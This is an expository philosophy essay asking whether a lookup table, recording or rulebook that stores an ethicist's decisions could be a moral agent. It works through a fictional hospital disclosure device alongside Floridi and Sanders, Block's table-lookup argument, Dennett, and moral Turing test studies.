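# Whether a lookup table or a recording of moral decisions can be a moral agent

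## Moral agents, recordings and lookup tables

A moral agent is something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example, and philosophers disagree about what else might qualify. A machine that stores other people's moral decisions is a good test case because its answers can be excellent even though it only finds the situation in a list and gives the decision written next to it.

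Such a machine might sit at the nurses' station of a hospital ward. For thirty years the hospital employed an ethicist whom everyone trusted, and staff most often asked her whether they may tell a relative a patient's diagnosis. Before she retired, she decided each kind of case that comes up, and a technician stored her decisions in the machine. Now a nurse enters the facts and the machine prints the ethicist's decision, "tell" or "do not tell". One evening a patient with a hereditary heart condition forbids anyone to tell his brother, who may well have the same condition and is due to run a marathon the next morning. The machine prints "tell". The nurse phones the brother and tells him, and he doesn't run the race.

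The nurse has overridden a patient's wishes, and the patient can demand that she justify it. He could also take the matter up with the ethicist, whose decision it was. It's much less clear that he could sensibly blame the device, or that his brother could sensibly thank it. Is the device a moral agent, or is it closer to a letter that the ethicist left in a drawer? (The hospital and the ethicist are fictional, and the question doesn't depend on whether she was right about medical confidentiality.)

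Gudmunsen's thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) describes a much larger machine of the same kind, the "Moral Decision Machine". Its database contains human moral decisions from hundreds of years of history, with an entry for almost any circumstance. Each entry records the physical facts of the case, the context, and the decision-maker's relationships and role. The machine gathers the same sort of facts about a live situation, searches for a relevantly identical entry, and does exactly what the human in that entry did. The hospital device is much cruder, but all of it fits on a page.

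### What makes something a moral agent

Philosophers have used "moral agent" loosely. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reviews several definitions. Some philosophers mean anyone whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, while others mean anyone who can act competently in moral matters, or anyone open to praise and blame. An entity can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. The hospital device handles one narrow moral matter competently, yet the staff would hardly say that it has obligations to the patient. Semler settles on "a genuine source of moral action", meaning, roughly, an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. Nurses get moral answers from the device, so in one sense it is a source of them. The dispute is over whether it is their genuine source or only passes on the ethicist's decisions.

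Acting takes more than moving or printing. The philosopher Philip Brey (2014) distinguishes actions, which come from intentional states such as beliefs and goals, from mere behaviour, such as blinking when sand gets in one's eye. For Brey, a moral agent's intentional states and actions follow moral considerations, which requires a capacity for moral deliberation, or reasoning about the right thing to do. In the hospital case, the ethicist did all the deliberating, years before the brother entered his race.

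Kenneth Einar Himma, who ties moral agency to being accountable for one's behaviour, gives a fuller list of conditions. He reports a general view on which two capacities are necessary for moral agency and together sufficient for it. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at the very least that one be the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen what B then does. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities:

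- an adequate understanding of moral concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "permissible";
- a grasp of basic moral principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- the ability to pick out the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant;
- the ability to apply the rules correctly in paradigm cases, for instance to see that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

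The device's results fit the last item on this list, since it gives the right verdict in standard cases. It does worse on relevance, because the ethicist chose which facts to ask about and the nurse reports them. Nothing in it obviously corresponds to a grasp of concepts or principles. Free choice is harder to judge, because a mechanism inside the device is the immediate cause of the printed word, but the ethicist is the reason the word is "tell" and not "do not tell".

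Himma also thinks that each of these capacities presupposes consciousness, since praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Semler argues that an entity without inner experience could still be a moral agent. If Himma is right, an unconscious device cannot be a moral agent, whatever method it uses to produce its decisions. The method matters most on views like Semler's, because anyone who thinks unconscious moral agents are possible has to explain which unconscious processes are sufficient.

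Moral agents are also easy to confuse with moral patients, which matter morally for their own sake. Semler's thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) describes patients as recipients and agents as actors. A small child is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Moral agents are commonly thought to be moral patients too, though Semler finds no immediately obvious reason why they must be. So even if a nurse can unplug the device without wronging it, that alone doesn't show that the device isn't a moral agent.

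A system's usefulness also doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent. Semler notes that some researchers in machine ethics want systems that behave as if they were moral agents, and leave aside whether they are. This is a sensible aim for a hospital. A device might halve the number of wrongful disclosures on a ward and still be no more a moral agent than a checklist is.

The strongest reason to count the device as a moral agent is that its answers are correct. Semler's thesis defends the view that handing a moral decision to an AI system replaces a moral action with, at best, moral behaviour, even when the system's outputs are reliable and accurate. Someone who rejects that view would still need an argument to get from "the device is always right" to "the device is a moral agent". The converse inference fails too, since humans often make moral mistakes and are still moral agents. Gudmunsen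 adds the case of an agent who refuses to respond to any moral reasons, though perfectly able to, and is still a moral agent.

### The disclosure table

The ethicist's decisions depend on three yes/no features: whether the patient consents to the disclosure, whether the relative is at risk (the diagnosis bears on the relative's own health), and whether the disclosure can wait (the staff could take another day to talk to the patient without anyone losing anything important). These features make 2³ = 8 situations, and the ethicist gave a verdict for each.

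| Situation | Patient consents | Relative at risk | Disclosure can wait | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | tell |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | tell |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | tell |
| 4 | yes | no | no | tell |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | do not tell |
| 6 | no | yes | no | tell |
| 7 | no | no | yes | do not tell |
| 8 | no | no | no | do not tell |

The marathon runner's case is situation 6. Without the race, it would be situation 5, where the staff have time to go back to the patient and try to persuade him. Situation 8 might involve a cousin who is leaving the country tonight and would like to know before she goes, but whose own health is not at risk.

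This is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each situation with a decision. The device only finds the row that matches the nurse's three answers and prints the decision in the last column. The ethicist had reasons for treating situations 5 and 6 differently, but the table does not contain those reasons.

### Four devices

A recording is a simpler thing than a lookup table. It is a fixed sequence of decisions that a machine plays back in order, whatever the situation. Suppose the technician had only taped the ethicist on one morning, when she dealt with situation 3, then 7, then 6. The tape holds "tell", "do not tell", "tell". If the next day brings the same three situations in the order 7, 6, 3, this happens:

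| Situation, in order of arrival | The recording plays | The lookup table prints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | tell | do not tell |
| 6 | do not tell | tell |
| 3 | tell | tell |

The recording discloses a diagnosis that the patient wanted to keep private and did not affect the relative's health. Then it advises silence when the brother is about to go running. The lookup table gives the ethicist's verdict each time because its output depends on the facts the nurse enters, not on the case's place in the queue.

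The three situations can arrive in six orders. The recording gets every case right in two of them (3, 7, 6 and 6, 7, 3) and only one case right in each of the other four. When the order is 6, 7, 3, it plays "tell" for the marathon runner, which is correct, but that verdict was recorded for a patient who had consented. A machine can therefore give a short run of correct answers even when the facts of the cases have no effect on its answers.

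Gudmunsen classes a tape recorder with hammers and thermometers, as things that are not agents of any kind. In that thesis, agency requires, among other things, internal representations of the environment, something like goals, and rules of operation that can change with experience. The disclosure table is a doubtful case at best by this standard, since its rows never change and it has no evident goals. It comes closer than the recording because it responds to differences between situations, but that isn't enough for agency on Gudmunsen's account.

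Most real lookup tables would be incomplete. If the ethicist never met an urgent case in which the patient refused, rows 6 and 8 would be blank. When the marathon runner's case came up, the device would print nothing or a default that the technician chose. A default of "do not tell" would match what the ethicist would have decided in situation 8 but would be badly wrong in situation 6.

The exhaustive table is at the opposite extreme. It has an entry for every situation, and every history of earlier exchanges, that could arise within a set limit. The disclosure table covers all eight of its own situations but treats each query as if it were the first. A nurse may report situation 5 on Monday, get "do not tell", spend the day trying to persuade the patient, and report situation 5 again on Tuesday. The ethicist might well have decided differently the second time, knowing that the patient had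 now refused twice, but the eight-row table prints the same verdict. An exhaustive table has a separate entry for "situation 5, after situation 5 yesterday". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine that works this way, choosing each reply by matching everything said so far. His example leaves open whether anyone could list moral decisions so completely.

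A rulebook, unlike a list of verdicts, is a set of general instructions from which one can derive decisions in many situations. For the hospital, two sentences are enough: *If the patient consents, tell. If the patient does not consent, tell only if the relative is at risk and the disclosure cannot wait.* The first sentence gives "tell" in situations 1 to 4, and the second gives "tell" in situation 6 and "do not tell" in 5, 7 and 8. Nobody could tell from the printouts alone whether a device applies this rulebook or stores all eight rows. The two devices differ when some of the ethicist's decisions are missing. Someone who had seen only her decisions in the six cases where the patient consented or the disclosure could wait might still have written down the same two sentences. A device that applied them would then have an answer for the marathon runner, while a table of those six cases would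 not. That answer would be a guess about what she would have decided, and it could be wrong.

### What would have happened otherwise

Much of the philosophical argument depends on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had things been different. The device prints "do not tell" for a patient in situation 5, but it would have printed "tell" if the disclosure could not have waited. Row 6 makes this counterfactual true, even if no urgent case ever arises and nobody ever consults that row. The same counterfactual is false of the recording, because the tape would have played whatever came next on it even if the case had been urgent.

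Some changes in the facts should leave the verdict unchanged. Of the twelve pairs of rows that differ in exactly one feature, five also differ in verdict: three where the patient's consent changes, one where the risk changes and one where the urgency changes. When the patient consents, neither risk nor urgency affects the verdict. A device has the right counterfactuals only if its answer changes in those five pairs and stays the same in the other seven.

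In each of the eight situations, the disclosure table and the rulebook would give the same answer as the ethicist. They can differ from her when a relevant fact has no column in the table. Suppose the patient refuses because his brother has been violent towards him and must not learn where he is. The ethicist would presumably have reconsidered, while the table and the rulebook would still yield "tell". A large enough exhaustive table would contain an entry for the violent brother and for every other such complication within its limit, so it would match what the ethicist would have said as well as what she did say.

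### Four answers

Philosophers disagree about whether even that much would make the device a moral agent. Behaviourists, in the relevant sense, hold that the right behaviour and the right capacities for behaviour are enough, however the device produces the behaviour. Block's opposing view, psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing behind it. The moral counterpart of this view is that a device could give all the right answers and still not be a moral agent because of how it arrives at them. John Searle, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), holds that following formal rules never by itself yields understanding, which would count against the rulebook as much as the table. Others define a moral agent by its responsiveness to reasons, meaning its capacity to recognise moral reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. For them, the question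 is whether finding the right row amounts to recognising a reason.

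## The view that right behaviour is enough

People have always had little besides behaviour to go on when they treat one another as moral agents. When a new nurse joins a ward, her colleagues decide whether to trust her with a patient's diagnosis by watching what she does, not by examining her brain. They credit her with discretion if she keeps a confidence under pressure. If she gossips, they blame her and notice how she responds, including whether she apologises and whether she acts differently next time.

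Behaviourists about moral agency ask why a machine that behaves rightly should have to pass a further test. Alan Turing argued similarly about thought in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, and instead of arguing about it we politely assume that everyone thinks. Suppose two nurses have behaved equally well for thirty years, and then a scan shows that one has a very unusual brain. Few people would conclude that she had never acted for a moral reason. If unusual wiring doesn't disqualify her as a moral agent, it's hard to see why it should disqualify a machine with the same record and the same capacities.

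Even behaviourists can deny that a recording of moral decisions is a moral agent. A system's capacities for behaviour matter as much as its record of past behaviour, and the recording would have played the same words if the facts had been different.

The argument from other people has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, behaviour is our best evidence of something else that makes a person a moral agent, and better evidence could outweigh it. On the stronger reading, the right behaviour and capacities are all it takes to be a moral agent. The difference rarely shows with humans, but it does with the hospital device, because the technician can open the case and find a lookup table.

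### Agency at a level of abstraction

The best-known theory of this kind comes from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They hold that something is an agent or a non-agent only relative to a level of abstraction, which is a set of features (called observables) that an observer has chosen to record. The nurse's level contains the facts she enters and the words the device prints. The technician's level also contains the stored rows and the mechanism that searches them. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi says that philosophy can learn to use such levels carefully from Turing, who settled what a judge may observe (a typed conversation) before asking how well a machine does.

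At a given level, Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that an observer would say it learns from experience.

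Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, treating a patient in hospital. Both respond to her condition, make their own decisions and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but an observer given only these facts can't tell which is which. They argue that anyone who accepts the human as a moral agent on this evidence should accept the machine too.

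The obvious objection is that W may have no intentions or free will. Floridi and Sanders answer that intentions are not observable at the level in question, and that we need to ask about them only when we want to assign responsibility. They concede that praising or blaming a piece of software would be ridiculous. In their view, the machine is not responsible but it is accountable, meaning that it is the source of the good or evil, and people may correct, disconnect or delete it.

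This concession considerably weakens their position, because a moral agent, as defined at the start, can both act for moral reasons and be morally responsible, and Floridi and Sanders claim neither for their machines. Himma would say that they have described something else, because accountability in his sense involves deserved praise and blame. If the hospital device passed their test, it would follow that the device is a source of moral good on the ward, but not that the patient could reasonably resent it.

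Other critics think the conditions are too easy to meet even for plain agency. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three. Floridi has since described large language models such as ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. Van Lier responds in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* with a narrower notion of an agent as something that things can be "up to". It's hard to say that anything was up to the hospital device when it printed "tell" for the marathon runner.

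### The three conditions applied to the devices

Suppose an observer watches each device for several weeks.

| Device | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable at the nurse's level? | Adaptable at the technician's level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | only with the play button | only if the tape runs by itself | no | no |
| Disclosure table | yes | no | no | no |
| Exhaustive table | yes | only if its histories include the passing of time | yes | no |

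The recording changes state when the nurse presses the button, but nothing she reports about the patient affects it. Kocarev and Koteska (2020), in *Digital me ontology and ethics*, say that a collection of data is not an agent, while a program that plays chess is. A tape is a collection of data with a motor to play it. It can still look adaptable, because a nurse who enters situation 7 on two different days may hear "tell" and then "do not tell". To find out that she has taught it nothing, she would have to know what it would have played if she had entered something else on the first day.

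The disclosure table is not autonomous because it does nothing between queries. This is a minor failing, since a timer that switched the device to standby at midnight would change its state without a stimulus. The lack of adaptability is a more serious obstacle, since nothing that happens on the ward changes the table's verdict for a given situation.

The exhaustive table is harder to classify, because its entries never change but its answers depend on what happened before. Suppose V(*h*, *s*) is the verdict stored for situation *s* after history *h*. On any given day the history so far is fixed, so the nurse uses a simpler rule, r(*s*) = V(*h*, *s*), which gives a verdict for each situation. On Monday *h* is empty and r(5) is "do not tell". By Tuesday *h* includes Monday's query, and if the ethicist would have changed her mind after a second refusal, r(5) is now "tell". An interaction has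 changed r, as adaptability requires, but V is the same. In the disclosure table, V doesn't depend on *h*, so r never changes.

Floridi and Sanders discuss a real machine that can also be seen in two ways. Menace, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s, learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a defeat the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made, after a draw he duplicates those beads, and after a win he quadruples them. Eventually Menace stops losing. Someone who watches only the games sees a player whose play changes with experience, but someone who can also see the beads sees one fixed procedure for drawing and replacing them. Floridi and Sanders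 say that at this second level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

By this reasoning the exhaustive table is adaptable at the nurse's level but not at the technician's. A critic who says that the technician's level shows what is really going on would also have to deny that Menace or any other learning program is adaptable, since one can always describe a program that learns as a fixed procedure acting on changing data. The critic might have to deny that people are adaptable too, if unchanging physical laws govern their brains.

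In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) nevertheless argue that the designer's view matters. They distinguish between agents run by tables that cannot be modified and agents whose tables can be modified in part or in full. They say that, from the designer's view, an agent with an unmodifiable table differs from a human being and is not a moral agent, and that the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They hold that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even when the table is fully modifiable and the agent meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

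Their argument bears directly on the exhaustive table, which is unmodifiable by definition. The formula hides a difference between the table and Menace. Michie didn't decide in advance how Menace would play after its fortieth game, but somebody did decide what the table would print on Tuesday after Monday's refusal. That person is the one to ask when the patient demands a justification for Tuesday's verdict. The designer's level therefore seems better for assigning responsibility. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they think levels are better or worse for particular purposes, but they can't also use the nurse's level to show that the table is a moral agent in the full sense.

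### The moral Turing test

One could let people judge instead of listing conditions. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, considered a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation in Turing's test to questions about morality. The machine passes if human judges can't identify it more often than chance. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn argues that passing a test of this kind is enough to show that a machine acts morally.

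Allen and his colleagues thought a conversational test would favour machines that are good at giving reasons over machines that act well. A judge could instead read descriptions of what a human and a machine did in similar cases, with identifying details removed. But a machine might then fail because it behaves noticeably better than people do. Their comparative version removes this problem by asking the judge which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick it significantly more often than the human.

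The disclosure table would fail the conversational test immediately, since its only outputs are "tell" and "do not tell". It might do very well in the comparative test, because its verdicts are the ethicist's and tired nurses on a night shift would often do worse. The exhaustive table would pass both tests if it covered enough conversation.

A device could pass the comparative test and still make serious mistakes. It could do better than the staff in ninety-nine ordinary cases and then print "do not tell" for the marathon runner, and the mistake would not show in the average. Allen and his colleagues recognised that the standard might be too low for this sort of reason, and that we might want a machine that never does worse in any comparison.

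Arnold and Scheutz (2016) reject the whole approach in *Against the moral Turing test* because a test based on imitation rewards a system for seeming like a person, which leaves room for deception and poor reasoning. They prefer verification, where engineers design a system to be transparent and to represent explicitly how norms lead to its decisions. The rulebook does best of the hospital devices by this standard, since anyone can read its two sentences and check which one applied. The disclosure table is equally open to inspection but contains only verdicts. A hospital therefore has a good reason to prefer the rulebook, but being easier to verify doesn't make the rulebook a moral agent.

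### What people say about machine judgements

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes, Brady and colleagues (2024) ran versions of these tests with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They showed a representative sample of 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked which passages came from a computer, and the participants did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 had in effect passed the comparative test and failed the original one. The researchers suggest that the apparent superiority of its evaluations may have helped participants identify them.

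Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, had 230 people evaluate human and machine responses to moral scenarios. The participants tended to prefer the machine's assessments but were less likely to agree with a judgement when they believed a machine had produced it.

In 2025, Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues used a more demanding human standard in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They had GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

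The readers who rated these pieces of text had no independent way to check the answers. "Correct" means that the advice seemed correct to them, and fluent or careful prose can raise all four scores together. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, readers agreed less with judgements they believed were machine-made, which shows that beliefs about the source also affect what readers say about the content. Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, remarks that he can call his phone smart without taking it to be thoughtful, insightful or wise. Readers can likewise call a paragraph thoughtful without thinking anything about whoever or whatever wrote it.

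In the newspaper comparison, participants read columns Appiah had already published, so the text on their screens was a stored human judgement, much like an entry in the ethicist's table. They presumably rated it well because Appiah had thought carefully about the dilemma, and nobody would conclude from the rating that the page was a moral agent. High ratings are useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the advice, because they show that it is well received. Researchers who want to know whether the advice's immediate source would have judged differently in a different case need other methods, including tests built to detect memorised answers.

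### Ethical behaviourism

John Danaher's ethical behaviourism offers a more principled reason to rely on conduct. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), Danaher argues that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being agreed to have significant moral status, we ought to give it the same status. If a robot reacts to injury, forms attachments and pleads for its life as a person would, we should treat it as we would a person, and the same goes for a robot that behaves like a dog. Danaher allows that something inner, such as the capacity to suffer, may be what gives a being its status. But he argues that we have only outward evidence of such things in anyone's case, so outward evidence has to be enough.

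This argument concerns moral patients, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to agents. If a robot can suffer and we treat it as a thing, we wrong it terribly, which is a reason to err on the side of treating it as a moral patient. Being generous about agency carries a different risk. If the hospital declared the device a moral agent, the patient whose wishes it overrode might be referred to the device for answers, while the ethicist and the managers who installed it avoided his questions.

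The available evidence differs too. Nobody can open a skull and see pain, so Danaher can fairly say that looking inside wouldn't settle whether someone suffers. It is often much easier to find out how a device arrives at a decision. The technician knows how the disclosure table works, so doesn't need to infer from the printouts that it may be deliberating. Danaher also counts observable operations of the brain as "behaviour", so it would be odd to ignore the observable operations of a machine.

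Jilles Smids (2020) makes a related objection in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*. He argues that the best version of Danaher's view ascribes moral status by inference to the best explanation of what we observe, and that a good explanation must consider how a robot came to behave as it does. The best explanation of a nurse keeping a secret is usually that she sees why it matters, whereas the device prints "do not tell" because the ethicist saw why it mattered and a technician stored her answer. Ethical behaviourism therefore gives little support for calling a device a moral agent when anyone can read its table. It does carry over to agency when we know nothing about the mechanism, for instance if the ward dealt with an unknown adviser over a text link.

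### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work supports the stronger reading, on which there may be no further fact behind the behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purposes, and predicts that it will act on them. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be something whose behaviour can be predicted from the intentional stance reliably and in great variety.

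A nurse who took the intentional stance towards the recording would soon make wrong predictions. If she supposed that it wanted to protect patients' privacy, she would expect "do not tell" in situation 7, and the tape might well play "tell". She could predict all eight of the disclosure table's verdicts correctly by supposing that it wants to respect the patient's wishes unless a relative is in danger and there is no time left. But she could predict them just as well by reading the page. Dennett notes that we can also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and that this adds nothing to what we could already predict. The disclosure table is a somewhat better candidate for the intentional stance than the lectern. It belongs with the thermostat, which Dennett places at the simplest end of a continuum, with human beings further along.

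An exhaustive table would be far too long for anybody to read, so the best way to predict what it would print about the violent brother, after a week of other queries, would be to ask what a wise and humane person would want to happen. Predicting its behaviour this way, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, would work reliably across an enormous range of topics, so by his criterion the table would have beliefs and desires.

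Dennett requires more than this for moral responsibility. *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), an essay about the murderous computer in the film *2001*, makes higher-order intentionality a necessary condition. This means having beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, such as wanting the patient to understand why his brother is frightened. Dennett saw little sign of it in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The disclosure table has none, but a long enough exhaustive table would contain everything the ethicist would have said about what the patient believed, what she wished he believed and whether she regretted her own advice.

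Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, applies ideas from Dennett and Floridi to existing language models. Porter gave a model moral dilemmas and then changed the circumstances, for instance by adding a personal relationship or social pressure. Unchanged decisions would have counted against the hypothesis that such systems show a degree of moral agency. The model adjusted its choices, and Porter concludes that the hypothesis is right. Porter also made the model deterministic, so that the same prompt always led to the same output. One could therefore, in principle, list every prompt up to a certain length next to the model's output, and the list would pass Porter's test exactly as well as the model did.

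### What the view must accept

If an exhaustive table is possible and behaves rightly, a behaviourist who accepts the stronger reading has to call it a moral agent. It would make the same decisions as the ethicist, give the same justifications, and apologise when she would, in the same words. The marathon runner could sensibly thank it and the patient could sensibly blame it, even though no one deliberates about either of them when the nurse makes her query.

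The view also makes the table's agency depend on entries that nobody ever uses. The device would only ever use a tiny fraction of its rows. The rest only ensure that it would have answered well in other circumstances, and without them it would be as limited as the recording. If a technician deleted all the rows that no nurse was ever going to need, the device would still print exactly the same words, but on this view it would no longer be a moral agent.

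Behaviourists can accept both results and point out that we also judge people partly by what they would have done, and that intuitions about so large a table may not be reliable. Or they can adopt the weaker reading, where good conduct is strong evidence of agency until someone examines the system's internal workings, but then they concede that those workings matter. Ned Block devised his conversation machine to argue that internal workings matter.

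## Block's conversation machine and the view that inner processing matters

Block describes a machine that could, in principle, hold an hour's conversation as well as a person does just by looking things up. He argues that it would have no intelligence. If he is right, being intelligent takes more than the capacity to behave intelligently, and a parallel argument might show that being a moral agent takes more than the capacity to behave well. Block writes only about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, so a person who is slow at everything is still intelligent in his sense.

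The idea is older than Block's paper. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces it to a casual mention by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956, and says that almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present the argument as a decisive objection to the claim that passing Turing's test is sufficient for intelligence.

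### The definition that Block attacks

Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test would make it meaningless to ask whether a machine had passed by luck. Whether a machine counted as intelligent would also depend on how easily the judges are fooled. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Someone who types "My father is afraid of everybody" may get a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. The program has no intelligence, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style is a bit mechanical.

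Block therefore leaves the judge out. He doubts that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on the notion of intelligence, but he grants for the sake of argument that they can. They could then define conversational intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, including things nobody ever does say, so a short run of lucky answers isn't enough.

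There were already three standard objections to defining mental states as dispositions to behave:

- Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a person is disposed to do because of one mental state depends on her other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease.
- Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain and are never disposed to show it.
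- A paralysed person can be in pain without being able to do any of the usual things about it.

The same cases count against defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly. A nurse who plays dumb during an inquiry isn't disposed to give sensible answers, but she is still intelligent.

Block's remedy is to replace the disposition with a capacity. Roughly, a disposition is a set of conditionals of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For a capacity, the conditionals also include an internal state: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". For the nurse, *s* would include wanting to be helpful, while for the hospital device it might only include having paper in the printer. The nurse at the inquiry and the paralysed patient both keep the capacity to reply sensibly, even though the nurse won't use it and the patient can't.

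Some behaviourists may feel that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block willingly makes this concession for them because he wants to show that even the improved definition fails. The older objections show at most that an intelligent being may lack the disposition, not that an unintelligent one could have it. Block's machine is supposed to fake intelligence perfectly, on every topic, without being intelligent. It is hard to see how anything could do this, although people can fake pain.

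### How the machine works

Consider every series of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many words and finitely many minutes, so the number of such strings is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps the sensible ones, in which every second sentence is a reasonable contribution given what came before it. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a particular person giving them, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. Four of the strings might begin like this, with the judge's sentences in the odd columns:

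| String | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Do you like hospitals? | Only the gardens. | Why the gardens? | Nobody takes my temperature there. |
| Q | Do you like hospitals? | Only the gardens. | What grows in them? | Roses, mostly. |
| R | Do you like hospitals? | I was born in one. | Do you remember it? | Not in any detail. |
| S | Are you a nurse? | Heavens, no. | Were you ever one? | For a week, in the war. |

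The judge types "Do you like hospitals?" The machine finds the strings that begin with this sentence, which are P, Q and R, and picks one at random. Suppose it picks Q and prints Q's second sentence, "Only the gardens." The judge then types "Why the gardens?", and the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far. Only P does, so it prints P's fourth sentence, about the temperature. The machine took the line about the gardens from Q, a string about roses, but the judge may well think that Aunt Bertha already had the joke about the temperature in mind when she mentioned them.

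Block also describes a version that searches a tree. The programmers write a single reply to each possible opening sentence, then a single reply to each thing the judge could say next, and so on. R drops out, because the tree has only one reply to the question about hospitals. P and Q share their first two sentences, which the tree stores once, so their eight sentences take up six places. McDermott points out that because the judge's sentences completely determine the machine's, the machine can find its place by looking only at what the judge has typed. He adds that each entry would have to include pauses. Otherwise the judge would notice that Aunt Bertha divides 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she adds 347 and 702.

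A comment posted under the name NedBlock (2010) explains that the programmers write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces that the judge could type in the time left, so the judge can't beat the machine just by saying something unexpected. Some of those sequences will describe devices that nobody has invented, and the programmers reply to these as an intelligent person would on hearing of one.

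Block's argument doesn't depend on typing either. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures at a given resolution is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences in a given time. Having such eyes wouldn't make the Martians unintelligent. If an intelligent being can have senses like these, programmers could in principle list everything it might see, hear and feel, and write down a movement for each case. A robot with this list would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

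### Whose intelligence it is

The machine is intelligent by the improved definition, because it has the capacity to reply sensibly whatever the judge says. Block thinks that anyone who knows how it works can see that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concludes that the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

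Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. If an intelligent person is at the other end, the radio gives sensible replies to anything one says into it, but nobody thinks the radio is intelligent. The machine, too, is a conduit for someone else's intelligence. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear each question, while the programmers finished their work before the judge asked any. Block therefore says that the machine really has the capacity to reply sensibly and the radio doesn't. He needs this difference because a behaviourist could dismiss the radio for lacking that capacity.

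In the hospital example, the equivalent of the radio is an intercom to the ethicist's house. The ethicist thinks about the marathon runner when the nurse calls over the intercom, but nobody thinks about him in particular when she uses the device, because the ethicist considered his kind of case years ago and may since have forgotten it.

Block's argument excludes at least one way of producing sensible replies but leaves many others open, and it doesn't require an intelligent being to work as we do. He imagines that we trade with Martians for years, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their psychological mechanisms differ from ours in many ways. It would be crude chauvinism, he says, to decide that they had never been intelligent. A moral version of the argument would likewise leave room for moral agents very unlike human beings.

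### Objections and replies

Block attributes the string-searcher's intelligence to its programmers, but he denies that the same must be true of every machine people build. Engineers might one day build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did much to produce it. The string-searcher is different because somebody thought of each of its replies. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers came up with that pun for that very conversation, and a colleague could reasonably credit that programmer with the cleverness.

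This reply matters for the ward example because human moral judgement also comes from teachers. Suppose the ethicist trained a young nurse for ten years. Her decision in a case they never discussed would owe a lot to the ethicist, but she would make it herself, whereas the ethicist made every decision in the table.

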